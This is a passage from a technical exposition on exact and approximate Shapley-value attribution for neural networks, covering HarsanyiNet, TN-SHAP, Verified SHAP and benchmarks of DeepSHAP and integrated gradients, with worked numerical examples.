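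The formula alone does not reduce the computation, because finding all the interactions of an ordinary network requires its output for every coalition. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) designed *HarsanyiNet*, a network in which each unit's activation is an interaction, so one forward pass computes them all.

### Units that behave like AND

A *Harsanyi unit* is a ReLU unit with an added gate that sets the result to zero if any of its inputs is zero. If $C_u$ is the set of inputs to unit $u$, its activation is

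$$z_u=\mathrm{relu}\Big(\sum_{c\in C_u}a_{uc}z_c\;\prod_{c\in C_u}\mathbf 1[z_c\neq0]\Big),$$

where $a_{uc}$ are weights and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the first layer, the inputs are the features minus their reference values, so an absent feature is zero.

Let $R_u$ be the set of features that a unit depends on, directly or through earlier units. Removing any feature in $R_u$ turns the unit off, and removing any other feature leaves it unchanged. The unit therefore has just one nonzero interaction, which belongs to the whole group $R_u$ and equals the unit's activation. The network's output is a weighted sum of all its units, with weights $w_u$, so linearity gives

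$$\phi_i=\sum_{u:\,i\in R_u}\frac{w_uz_u}{|R_u|}.$$

For example, take a network with three units, the input (2, 1, 1) and a reference of zero.

| Unit | Features needed | Activation | Output weight | Contribution | Share of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=\mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2)$ | $x_1,x_2$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| $b=\mathrm{relu}(x_2+x_3)$ | $x_2,x_3$ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $c=\mathrm{relu}(a+b)$ | $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

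The output is 7, and the Shapley values are (2, 3, 2). Unit $c$ receives $x_2$ through both $a$ and $b$ but counts it only once. Checking all eight coalitions gives the same values.

The gate changes the predictions as well as the explanation. Removing $x_2$ would raise unit $a$ from 1 to 2 without the gate, but the gate makes unit $a$ fall to zero. The strict gate also makes the output jump when a feature reaches its reference value. If $x_3=1$, unit $b$ is close to 1 for a very small positive $x_2$ but 0 when $x_2$ is exactly 0. Chen, Lou and colleagues use a smoother gate that is easier to train and is still exactly zero when any input is zero, so the attributions remain exact.

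During training, the network also learns which earlier units should feed into each unit. Each connection is a yes-or-no choice with no useful gradient, so the training algorithm uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead.

### HarsanyiNet in practice

Chen, Lou and colleagues compared HarsanyiNet's accuracy with that of ShapNets they had trained with the published ShapNet code.

| Dataset | HarsanyiNet | Shallow ShapNet | Deep ShapNet |
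|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.16% | 40.18% | 93.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.34% | 20.48% | 73.51% |
| Census income | 84.57% | 84.14% | 84.72% |
| Yeast | 59.91% | 57.17% | 59.70% |
| TV news | 82.20% | 79.72% | 82.46% |

The shallow ShapNet computes exact Shapley values but is noticeably less accurate on the image datasets, while all three designs score almost the same on the tabular datasets. HarsanyiNet's advantage over deep ShapNets is less certain, because Wang, Wang and Inouye had reported accuracies of 82.06 percent on CIFAR-10 and 99.50 percent on MNIST for a deep ShapNet. With those figures, HarsanyiNet's lead on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 16 points to 7, and it falls slightly behind on MNIST. The comparison also includes no ordinary network of the same size, so it doesn't measure how much the gates reduce accuracy.

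The attributions matched Shapley values from full enumeration to within rounding error, about $10^{-7}$. For images, this test treated 12 randomly chosen variables as the players and left everything else unchanged, because enumeration over the whole image was impossible.

The players in HarsanyiNet's image models are positions on a grid of features, which an ordinary convolutional layer computes from the image. The exact attributions therefore belong to these positions, not to pixels. The largest model had a grid of 16 by 16 positions, followed by ten Harsanyi blocks with 512 channels each. An absent position has all its features set to zero, which may not correspond to any change one could make to the image. Passing the attributions back to the pixels would require another method, with its own errors.

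HarsanyiNet's reference is also part of the network, so setting it to something other than zero would change when the gates close and therefore what the network predicts. The earlier mortality example compared the same person with two different backgrounds, which a single trained HarsanyiNet can't do. A shallow ShapNet can make such comparisons, and can also provide marginal Shapley values, because a new reference only shifts its output by a constant.

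The largest model can use at most 2,560 of the $2^{256}$ possible groups of positions on a 16-by-16 grid, because AND-like units at the same position share the same group. Chen, Lou and colleagues argue that this limited number can still replace an ordinary network, because ordinary networks use few interactions. They computed the interactions in several trained networks, including ResNet-32 and VGG-16, and found that most were close to zero.

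This supports the design but isn't conclusive. A network could use few interactions for each image but different ones across images, while HarsanyiNet must use the same groups, learned during training, for every image. The image measurements also covered only interactions between a sample of regions, rather than between all pixels. The accuracy on CIFAR-10 is more direct evidence that the design can learn a moderately difficult task.

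### Fitting a tensor network

One can also keep the network and fit a *surrogate* to it, a stand-in function whose Shapley values are easy to compute. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) does this with TN-SHAP, whose surrogate is multilinear, meaning linear in each feature separately.

A multilinear function of $n$ features has $2^n$ coefficients, one for each group of features. A *tensor network* represents the table of coefficients as a product of small tables connected in a chain or a tree. The size of the connections, called the bond dimension, limits how complex the interactions between features can be. With 50 features and a bond dimension of 16, a chain needs about 25,600 numbers instead of $10^{15}$.

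The three-feature function above shows how TN-SHAP extracts a Shapley value. Let $z_j$ be 1 if feature $j$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The multilinear function that reproduces all eight outputs has the Harsanyi interactions as its coefficients:

$$g=z_1+2z_1z_2+z_1z_3+z_2z_3-z_1z_2z_3.$$

To find the Shapley value of $x_2$, TN-SHAP subtracts the surrogate's output without $x_2$ from its output with it. For each other feature, it supplies the absent state plus $t$ times the present state, where $t$ is a *selector weight*. Multiplying out these sums produces every coalition of the other features, and a coalition with $s$ members has the factor $t^s$. The difference is therefore a polynomial,

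$$G_2(t)=m_0+m_1t+m_2t^2,$$

where $m_s$ is the total contribution of $x_2$ over all coalitions of size $s$.

Evaluating the surrogate at $t=0$, $\tfrac12$ and 1 gives 0, 2 and 5. The coefficients follow from three linear equations:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&\tfrac12&\tfrac14\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}m_0\\m_1\\m_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\\5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The solution is (0, 3, 2). This step is called the Vandermonde solve because a matrix whose rows contain successive powers of a number is a *Vandermonde matrix*. The Shapley formula weights the three sizes by 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so the result is $\tfrac36+\tfrac23=1.17$, as before. For $n$ features, the method evaluates the surrogate twice at each of $n$ values of $t$, instead of evaluating $2^n$ coalitions.

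Each feature enters the tensor network as a pair of numbers, $(x_j, 1)$ if present and $(0, 1)$ if absent, so the required sum of states is $(tx_j,\,1+t)$. The paper's derivation uses this sum, but its printed pseudocode uses $(tx_j,\,1)$, which would give $x_2$ a Shapley value of 0.17 in this example instead of the correct 1.17. Integrating the polynomial produced by the simpler pair from 0 to 1 does give 1.17. This is Owen's formula for the multilinear extension, and it needs no system of equations.

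The pair $(0,1)$ also determines the value function. On standardized data, the simplest version of the method replaces an absent feature with its mean, so the reference is the mean input.

### How much faster TN-SHAP is

Heidari and colleagues report that TN-SHAP is 25 to 1,000 times faster than KernelSHAP-IQ, a sampling-based method, at comparable accuracy. These figures exclude the time needed to fit the surrogate. On a diabetes dataset with 10 features, TN-SHAP took 2.8 milliseconds per explanation, compared with 88 for KernelSHAP-IQ with 100 model evaluations and 635 with 1,000. Fitting added 65 milliseconds per explanation, even though about 100 similar patients shared each surrogate. With fitting time included, TN-SHAP was 1.3 to 9 times faster.

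TN-SHAP's attributions to single features had an average cosine similarity of 0.994 to the exact values from enumeration (1 means the same direction). The similarity was only 0.64 for interactions between pairs of features and 0.14 for groups of three. KernelSHAP-IQ reached 0.992 for single features. Because 10 features have only 1,024 coalitions, it should have been exact with a budget of 10,000 evaluations, but its similarity stayed at 0.992. KernelSHAP-IQ and the reference calculation may have replaced absent features differently, so the small difference between the two methods is not good evidence that TN-SHAP is more accurate.

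The networks in these tests, with three hidden layers and 8 or 10 input features, were also small enough to enumerate every coalition. Fitting one surrogate took around 250 evaluations of the original network, about the same as enumerating all 256 coalitions of 8 features for one input. The method saved evaluations by reusing the surrogate for neighboring inputs.

The largest tests used synthetic functions with 100 features, of which only 10 mattered. With 1,000 evaluations per function, TN-SHAP identified 76 to 98 percent of the important features on average, depending on the type of function. The method could save the most computation under these conditions, but a trained network may have many more relevant features and a less regular structure.

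### Networks that need no surrogate

If the predictive model is itself a multilinear tensor network, TN-SHAP computes its Shapley values exactly for the chosen reference. Computing exact values can also be feasible for a *binarized network*, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1.

Suppose the inputs are also +1 or −1 and there is one reference input. Switching a feature then changes each first-layer sum by 2, −2 or 0. Many coalitions produce the same sums, so an algorithm can count them together. It goes through the features one at a time and keeps a table of how many coalitions have each size and combination of first-layer sums. For each entry in the table, it then runs the remaining layers with and without the feature it is explaining.

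With 30 features and two first-layer neurons, the table has at most 27,000 entries, while enumeration would go through about 537 million coalitions of the other 29 features. But each additional first-layer neuron multiplies the maximum number of entries by 30, and with five neurons that maximum exceeds the number of coalitions. Adding layers only makes each evaluation longer. The width of the first layer therefore limits this algorithm, and practical image networks are far too wide for it.

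This does not contradict the hardness proof by Marzouk and colleagues. The weighted votes in that proof are hard to analyze when the weights can be large, because few coalitions may then share the same total.

### Explaining a different model

The main objection to these methods is that an exact explanation of a surrogate or restricted model does not explain the network someone actually uses. How serious this is depends on which model makes the decisions.

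A bank that uses a HarsanyiNet to approve loans gets exact Shapley values for those decisions. The remaining objection is that the HarsanyiNet may be less accurate than another network, though on tabular data the loss may be small. If the bank already uses another network, a HarsanyiNet trained on the same data doesn't explain it. Two networks can agree on most applicants and still rely on different features, as the house-price networks did. Wang, Wang and Inouye acknowledge that a ShapNet cannot explain other networks.

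TN-SHAP is meant for networks already in use, so the objection applies to it directly. Heidari and colleagues respond by bounding the error. If the surrogate's output is within $\varepsilon$ of the original's for every coalition, each Shapley value is within $2\varepsilon$ of the correct one. They also recommend checking how well the surrogate fits nearby data, and say that a larger bond dimension or a smaller neighborhood usually helps when the fit is poor.

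The bound is correct but hard to use. Confirming that it holds for a given $\varepsilon$ would require comparing the two models on all $2^n$ coalitions, which the surrogate is meant to avoid. The bound can also be loose: if 20 features share a total attribution of 1, the average share is 0.05, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 allows an error of 0.1 in each.

One of Heidari and colleagues' experiments shows that a good average fit is not a reliable substitute for the bound. They fitted small tensor networks to multilinear functions of four features. Over 30 runs with a bond dimension of 2, the surrogates explained an average of 96 percent of the variance in the outputs. Yet the average $R^2$ for the single-feature Shapley values was −0.45, which is worse than always predicting their mean. Heidari and colleagues point out that these Shapley values varied little, so small absolute errors had a large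 effect on $R^2$. That explanation is fair, but a user who checked only the fit to the outputs would have missed the problem.

The verification algorithm by Boetius and colleagues avoids the objection because it works on the original network and uses marginal Shapley values. It finishes immediately for a linear model. For a ReLU network, it can finish early if fixing a few features as present or absent makes the effect of the explained feature linear in the remaining features. Its running time grows exponentially in the worst case, while HarsanyiNet always needs only one forward pass.

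## Measured error against exact and sampled Shapley values (2019–2026)

Testing these methods directly requires a trained network whose Shapley values have been computed exactly or estimated from enough samples to leave little noise. Ancona and colleagues ran such a test in 2019, when they introduced DASP, and knew of no thorough earlier one. They found that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients were fast but gave only rough approximations. Boetius and colleagues have since computed exact values for networks with more features, but they used them to evaluate sampling methods rather than DeepSHAP.

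### Two ways to score an attribution

Suppose $\phi_i$ are the Shapley values of $n$ features and $\hat\phi_i$ a method's attributions. The *root-mean-square error* (RMSE) measures how far the numbers are from each other:

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2}.$$

The *Spearman rank correlation* compares only the order. It is 1 if both lists rank the features identically and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties and $d_i$ is the difference between a feature's two ranks, it equals

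$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_id_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

On functions A and B, the two measures give very different impressions. The table includes occlusion, which removes one feature at a time.

| Method | Attributions for A | RMSE | Attributions for B | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | (1.5, 0.5) | – | (3, −1) | – |
| Gradient times input | (2, 1) | 0.50 | (6, −2) | 2.24 |
| Occlusion | (2, 1) | 0.50 | (2, −2) | 1.00 |
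| DeepLIFT, Rescale | (1.33, 0.67) | 0.17 | (4, −2) | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | (1.33, 0.67) | 0.17 | (3, −1) | 0 |

Every method ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$ on both functions, so every rank correlation is 1, whatever the RMSE.

Rank correlation can also be high despite a serious mistake when there are more features. If a method puts the most important of 18 features last and keeps the others in the right order, the correlation is still 0.68. The mistake would show up in the RMSE, but RMSE is in the units of the network's output, so its values aren't comparable across tasks.

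### Three networks and a zero reference

Ancona and colleagues trained three networks and estimated baseline Shapley values for each, with zero standing in for every absent feature.

| Task | Network | Features | Ground truth | Inputs explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | fully connected | 18 | exact, 262,144 evaluations per input | 100 |
| Patterns in DNA | two convolutional layers, average pooling, one dense layer | 200 | about 800,000 sampling iterations per input | 50 |
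| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-5: two convolutional layers with max pooling, three dense layers | 784 | sampling, 6 million evaluations | 50 |

The Parkinson's network predicts a symptom score between 0 and 176 from a patient's age, sex and 16 voice measurements. Because there are only 18 features, the researchers could enumerate every coalition, so this is the only one of the three tests with no sampling noise in the ground truth. DASP came closer to the exact values than the other biased methods, even when it used far fewer than the 18 possible coalition sizes.

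On the DNA network, the best backpropagation method used Rescale on the convolutional layers and RevealCancel on the dense layer, as Shrikumar and colleagues had recommended for this kind of task. Only DASP and the sampling methods did better. RevealCancel was not the best rule for every layer, despite its advantage on single neurons.

The gap between DASP and the other biased methods was large on the digit network. The backpropagation methods also gave noisier-looking maps, which Ancona and colleagues tentatively attribute to these methods' greater sensitivity to local gradients. Occlusion seemed to overstate the importance of some regions and understate that of others. It can overstate importance when features interact. In Function A, removing either feature from the complete input also removes their joint contribution, so occlusion counts that contribution twice and the attributions sum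 to 3, although the output rose by only 2. Occlusion can understate importance when the function is a maximum. For $\max(5,4,0)$ with references of zero, it gives (1, 0, 0), because removing the 5 lowers the maximum only to 4 and removing the 4 doesn't change it, while the Shapley values are (3, 2, 0).

The results apply only indirectly to DeepSHAP, which the benchmark left out as equivalent to Rescale. The equivalence holds for the Parkinson's and DNA networks, because average pooling is a weighted sum. But LeNet-5 has max-pooling layers, where Lundberg and Lee's original 2017 design would use Max SHAP to divide the credit. The digit result may still describe the software most people use, since DeepExplainer doesn't implement Max SHAP, but it doesn't show how well the original design would have done.

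### How good the ground truth was

Sampled ground truth contains noise of its own. If that noise is independent of the method under test, the expected squared error one measures is

$$\text{true squared error}+\text{variance of the ground truth}.$$

The second term is the same for every deterministic method, so it doesn't change which one has the lowest expected error. But it makes the most accurate methods look relatively worse than they are.

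Six million evaluations are enough for about 7,600 random orderings of 784 pixels. If each image received six million, the noise in a pixel's estimated value is about 1/87 of the spread of its contribution between orderings. If all 50 images shared them, each image had about 150 orderings and the noise is about 1/12 of that spread. The run times suggest that each image received six million. The digit calculation took about four hours, while some 40 million sampling iterations on DNA took 45 minutes, so if the digits had used only six million evaluations in total, each evaluation would have taken far longer than a DNA iteration.

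Black pixels can inflate the rank correlation for digits. The Shapley formula assigns exactly zero to a pixel that is zero in both the image and the reference, and so do Rescale, integrated gradients and occlusion. Suppose 150 of the 784 pixels have ink and all of them raise the output. A method that ranked those 150 in random order would still have an expected rank correlation of about 0.985 over the whole image, because it separates ink from background correctly. The correlation over the inked pixels alone would be near zero. A high rank correlation is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy for images with many unchanged pixels than for a table of 18 measurements.

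### When sampling overtakes a fast method

Random sampling has a typical error of $s/\sqrt M$ after $M$ orderings, where $s$ is the standard deviation of one ordering's contribution. It catches up with a method whose fixed error is $b$ when

$$M=\frac{s^2}{b^2}.$$

For $x_1$ in function A, $s$ is 0.5 and Rescale's error is 1/6, so sampling needs nine orderings to match it. In function B, $s$ is 1 and so is Rescale's error. A single random ordering is as accurate, on average, as the whole DeepLIFT calculation. (With two features one would simply evaluate all four coalitions, but the formula works for any number.)

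The fast methods have a greater advantage on larger inputs. One ordering of 784 pixels takes 785 runs of the network, while Rescale still needs two runs and a backward pass. A rough attribution from Rescale may be the only practical one if a user needs millions of explanations.

DASP falls between these extremes. With all 18 coalition sizes, it needs 648 propagations for one Parkinson's patient, which take about as much computation as 1,300 ordinary evaluations, or 68 random orderings. Ancona and colleagues found that unbiased sampling needed significantly more evaluations than DASP to reach the same error on all three networks. This is good evidence that propagating distributions is efficient on small feed-forward networks, but not that DASP is more accurate than DeepLIFT for the same amount of computation, because DeepLIFT uses a fixed and far smaller amount.

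Kernel SHAP, which estimates all the values together by weighted regression, needed significantly more evaluations than DASP on DNA and did worse than simple sampling on digits. The researchers suspected that its assumption of linearity was the cause, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they also note that the version they ran, without a regularizer, converges to exact Shapley values on any network. More likely, interactions between pixels act as noise in the regression, which has to determine 784 unknowns at once, and this noise is large when there are few samples.

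The same issue affects the choice of ground truth, because an estimator that converges to the correct values can still be a poor reference at the number of samples used in practice. Chen and colleagues' survey of model-agnostic estimators found that SGD-Shapley, which fits the same regression by stochastic gradient descent, had high bias compared with other approaches even though it converges in theory.

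### A decoder with twelve input bits

Bödeker, Kusters and Müller (2025) compared DeepSHAP with exact Shapley values in *On the interpretability of neural network decoders*, a study of networks that help correct errors in a quantum memory. The memory stores one logical qubit in seven physical ones. Repeated parity measurements reveal where errors may have occurred without reading the stored information, and a *decoder* uses the results to predict whether the errors have flipped the logical qubit.

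Bödeker and colleagues used DeepSHAP to find out whether their decoder combined certain parity bits with certain flag bits, as a good decoder for their seven-qubit code must. A fault during a measurement can spread to two qubits, and the code can't correct this "hook error" from the parity bits alone. The flag bits come from extra measurements that detect hook errors.

The accuracy test used a fully connected decoder with 12 inputs: three parity bits and three flag bits from each of two rounds. Exact Shapley values were computed for 14,000 data points by going through every subset of the inputs, about 57 million combinations of subset and data point. Bits absent from a subset took their average value, estimated from 1,000 training samples.

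Bödeker and colleagues then calculated how strongly the attributions to each pair of bits correlate across the data, once with the exact Shapley values and once with DeepSHAP. The two correlation matrices had similar patterns. DeepSHAP seemed to give more credit to the combinations that indicate hook errors, but they concluded that the difference didn't change their interpretation.

That conclusion fits how they used the attributions, which was mainly to find pairs of bits whose attributions rise and fall together. During training, for example, the correlation for hook-error pairs diverged from the correlation for other pairs at about the time the decoder learned to correct any single fault. Another decoder, which predicted two kinds of flip at once, performed worse, and its attributions for one kind showed a pattern that matters only for the other.

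The test is much weaker evidence about individual explanations. A correlation matrix doesn't change if a method doubles every attribution to one bit or adds the same constant to all of them, so DeepSHAP could reproduce the matrix and still give a bit twice its correct share in every prediction. A tendency to give extra credit to hook-error combinations matters more than the same error elsewhere, because the researchers were looking for those combinations and the error could make a decoder seem to have learned the rule more firmly than it had.

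The networks in the main analysis also differ from the one in the test. They are recurrent networks with *LSTM* units, which multiply neuron outputs to control what is kept in memory, and they take a variable number of measurement rounds as input. The test had neither products nor long sequences, both of which add places where DeepSHAP's chain rule can fail.

The exact calculation and DeepSHAP may also use different value functions. The exact calculation replaces absent bits with their averages, such as 0.1, while SHAP's implementation of DeepSHAP averages attributions over the background samples. The difference is probably small if most bits are usually 0. For example, $\mathrm{relu}(s+u-1)$ is 1 only if a parity bit $s$ and a flag bit $u$ are both 1. If each is independently 1 a tenth of the time, then at (1, 1) using average bits gives each bit 0.5, and the marginal version, which averages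 over background samples, gives each 0.495. The gap can be larger for bits that are often 1, and part of the measured difference would then come from the value functions rather than from DeepSHAP's approximation.

### Exact values by proof

*Verified SHAP*, the algorithm by Boetius and colleagues, avoids full enumeration by working with groups of coalitions. A group consists of all coalitions that include certain features and exclude certain others. If a group has fixed $s$ features, $r$ of them as present, its total weight in the Shapley formula is

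$$\Lambda=\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}.$$

The algorithm computes lower and upper bounds on the explained feature's contribution within each group, multiplies them by the group's weight, and adds up the lower and upper bounds separately. The true Shapley value must lie between the two sums, and splitting groups brings the sums closer together.

In the three-feature function $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ at (3, 2, 1), with a reference of zero, adding $x_2$ raises the sum by 2. A ReLU passes on between none and all of an increase, so the contribution of $x_2$ is always between 0 and 2. With a single group, its Shapley value has the same bounds.

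Splitting on $x_1$ gives two groups with weight 1/2 each:

- If $x_1$ is present, the ReLU is on with or without the other features, so $x_2$ always contributes exactly 2.
- If $x_1$ is absent, the ReLU's output is 0 without $x_2$ and at most 1 with it, so $x_2$ contributes between 0 and 1.

The Shapley value is therefore between $\tfrac12\times2+\tfrac12\times0=1$ and $\tfrac12\times2+\tfrac12\times1=1.5$. Only the group without $x_1$ needs another split. In that group, the contribution is 0 when $x_3$ is also absent (weight 1/3) and 1 when $x_3$ is present (weight 1/6). The exact value is $1+\tfrac16\approx1.17$.

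The algorithm saved work by keeping the two coalitions that contain $x_1$ in one group. In a larger network, a single group can hold millions of coalitions.

The intermediate bounds can be used to test DeepSHAP even if the algorithm never reaches the exact value. Rescale gives $x_2$ an attribution of 1.33, which is consistent with the bounds 1 and 1.5. If a later interval excludes 1.33, the attribution is wrong by at least the distance from 1.33 to that interval.

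Boetius and colleagues use a similar idea to score estimators on a dataset of steel plates, where they have bounds but no exact values. They measure error as the distance from the estimate to the nearer bound, and they call this measure optimistic. However, it can overstate the error when the estimate lies inside the interval, because an estimate at the midpoint could be exactly right and would still get an error of half the interval's width. Setting the error to zero inside the interval would give a true lower limit.

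### How far the proofs reach

The table gives median times for marginal Shapley values with 100 background inputs. The *half-range* is half the distance between the upper and lower bounds, as a percentage of the output being explained.

| Dataset | Features | Half-range at most 10% | Half-range at most 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
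| Credit default | 23 | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Auto | 25 | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 49 s | 322 s | not within 600 s |
| Annealing | 38 | 269 s | not within 600 s | not within 600 s |
| Sonar | 60 | 13 s | not within 600 s | not within 600 s |

The Sonar result, with $2^{60}$ coalitions, provides little information about most features. If the 60 features shared the output equally, each would get 1.7 percent of it, but the interval extends 10 percent in each direction. In a separate run on one input, the half-range fell to 1.13 percent after 400 seconds, which is narrow enough to identify features with large attributions but too wide to check a typical one.

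On the mushroom data, running time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, in networks with one hidden layer of up to 32,768 neurons. All but the smallest of these networks classified almost every mushroom correctly, and the researchers suspect that they had similar decision boundaries. Running time depended more on the type of nonlinearity. Computing exact values took 25 seconds for a small ReLU network and 670 seconds for one with the smooth tanh function, which has no straight pieces to use in computing the bounds.

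With this ground truth, Boetius and colleagues tested several estimators that sample coalitions, using the mean input as the only reference. LeverageSHAP, a variant of Kernel SHAP with a different sampling scheme, had a lower mean squared error than Kernel SHAP. TreeMSR did well on some datasets and badly on others, an inconsistency that had not appeared in earlier tests on tree-based models. An estimator's accuracy on one kind of model therefore does not always predict its accuracy on another.

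They also compared the largest errors of these estimators with their own bounds. Neither Kernel SHAP nor TreeMSR reached the accuracy of the verified values within the memory of one GPU. On the mushroom data, 100 repetitions of Kernel SHAP took 346 seconds and the exact answer took 25. But a single repetition took about 3.5 seconds, and many users would accept its error, so the proofs are more useful for checking a method than for replacing one.

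DeepSHAP would be a natural candidate for such a check because the runs in the table use marginal Shapley values over 100 background inputs, the quantity DeepExplainer tries to estimate. Boetius and colleagues name DeepSHAP among the existing estimators but score only those that sample coalitions.

Selection could also bias a test of DeepSHAP on these networks. Verified SHAP finishes quickly when the network is nearly linear across large groups of coalitions. Across the tabular networks, the logarithm of the number of groups it needed correlated at 0.956 with the logarithm of the width of its initial bounds. DeepSHAP should also do best on nearly linear networks, so the networks with exact values available may well be the ones on which it is most accurate.

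### Scoring against the right target

An error figure has no clear meaning unless the value function that defines the reference Shapley values is stated. An earlier example used a linear model that ignores $x_2$, with a correlation of 0.9 between the features. DeepSHAP gave (1, 0), and the conditional Shapley values were (0.55, 0.45). DeepSHAP's RMSE is therefore 0.45 against the conditional values and zero against the marginal Shapley values.

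Chen and colleagues classify FastSHAP, a trained network that predicts Shapley values in one pass, as an estimator of conditional values and DeepSHAP as an estimator of marginal ones. If a benchmark scores both against conditional values, DeepSHAP's error includes the difference between marginal and conditional values, which a better approximation of the network wouldn't remove. Scoring both against marginal values would be unfair to FastSHAP in the same way.

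Conditional ground truth is also hard to obtain, because few people match the explained person on every feature in a coalition. Chen and colleagues point out that if one condition is a height of exactly 5.879 feet, the only matching person in the data may be the one being explained. Accepting heights within 0.025 feet finds more people, but it requires a definition of similarity and still fails when the coalition contains many features. The true conditional averages are known only in very simple cases, such as synthetic data from a normal distribution. Errors measured against conditional values on real data therefore usually include an unknown error in the ground truth, which more computation may not reduce as it would sampling noise.

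The 2019 benchmark is easier to interpret in this respect, because baseline Shapley values need only the network and the reference. But its errors are for a single zero reference, while most DeepSHAP users average over a background. For any one explanation, the RMSE of the averaged attributions can't exceed the average RMSE for the separate references, since errors with opposite signs partly cancel. Calculating that limit requires the error for each reference in the background, so the benchmark's error for the zero reference is not enough.

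### When the order survives

Whether a wrong attribution changes the order of two features depends on the gap between them. If $e_i$ and $e_j$ are their errors, the order is safe whenever

$$|\phi_i-\phi_j|>|e_i|+|e_j|.$$

In function A, the Shapley values differ by 1 and Rescale's errors shrink that gap by 1/3, so Rescale still ranks the features correctly. Adding $0.8x_2$ to the function raises the second feature's attribution by 0.8 under both methods, which gives Shapley values of (1.5, 1.3) and Rescale values of (1.33, 1.47). The errors are the same as before, but Rescale now ranks the features in the wrong order because their Shapley values differ by only 0.2.

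A few dominant features should therefore stay at the top under any reasonable method, but the order in the middle of the list is unreliable. Noise from a small background dataset had a similar effect on the intensive-care rankings. Rescale's errors, however, would repeat in every run and make a wrong order look stable.

Features that play the same role are especially easy to misrank, because their Shapley values are equal and even a tiny error puts one above the other. Agreement between Rescale and integrated gradients is weak evidence that a ranking is right, because the two methods can produce the same error, as they do for the minimum of two inputs.

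Attributions must be more accurate when their magnitudes matter than when only their ranking does. A ranking is enough to choose which pixels to inspect or which neurons to repair. But a bank needs accurate magnitudes if it tells applicants how many points each feature took off their score, or if it passes attributions back to another institution's model.

### Interactions, depth and distance from the reference

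These methods differ from exact Shapley values because of interactions between inputs. The neural-operator experiments fit this pattern, since integrated gradients did much worse on the shallow-water model than on equations whose input regions interacted little.

Parity is an extreme case of interaction, because every bit can reverse the effect of the others. Two bits have the parity

$$h=x_1+x_2-2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2-1),$$

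which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Applying the same formula to $h$ and a third bit gives the parity of all three. At (1, 1, 1) with a reference of zero, the output is 1 and the three bits play identical roles, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | – |
| DeepSHAP (Rescale) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.47 |
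| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.47 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

Rescale assigns all the attribution to $x_3$ and none to the first two bits, because those two cancel in $h$, which is 0 for both the input and the reference. Integrated gradients assigns $x_3$ a negative attribution, because raising it lowers the output along two thirds of the straight line from the reference to the input. Both methods satisfy efficiency, but they differ from the Shapley values on which bits matter most.

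A trained decoder does not have to calculate parity this way, but its task involves similar cancellations, so DeepSHAP's success on one decoder may not carry over to a larger one.

This error arises from depth, when the chain rule joins the two-bit parity steps. Rescale attributes each step correctly in isolation when both bits change from 0 to 1. If the network combined $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, Rescale would give all the credit to $x_1$ instead. Deep ShapNets lose exactness in a similar way when they join their stages.

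A deeper network need not have larger errors, because even a hundred layers add no error if their ReLUs never switch between coalitions. The three networks in the 2019 benchmark can't isolate the effect of depth, because they also differ in task, number of features and type of layer. A cleaner test would be to train networks of different depths to similar accuracy on one dataset with about 20 features, enumerate the coalitions, and compare the errors relative to the total attribution.

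The effect of the reference is easier to calculate. Let the reference for function A move along the line from (0, 0) toward the input (2, 1), and let $t$ be the fraction of the way it has moved. Rescale gives (4/3, 2/3) for every $t$ up to 1/3. The exact Shapley values change:

$$\phi_1=\frac32-\frac t2,\qquad \phi_2=\frac12+\frac t2.$$

Rescale's error for each feature therefore has size $\tfrac16-\tfrac t2$, which halves when the reference has moved a sixth of the way. From a third of the way onward, the ReLU no longer switches off for any coalition, so Rescale is exact.

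By the same reasoning, DeepSHAP's error is likely to be larger when bright photographs are compared with an all-black image, and smaller when a patient is compared with a background of similar patients. But choosing a nearby reference to reduce the error changes what the attributions explain. At $t=1/3$, they explain a rise from 0 to 2 that starts at (0.67, 0.33), and someone who wants to know what distinguishes the input from (0, 0) still needs the values (1.5, 0.5).
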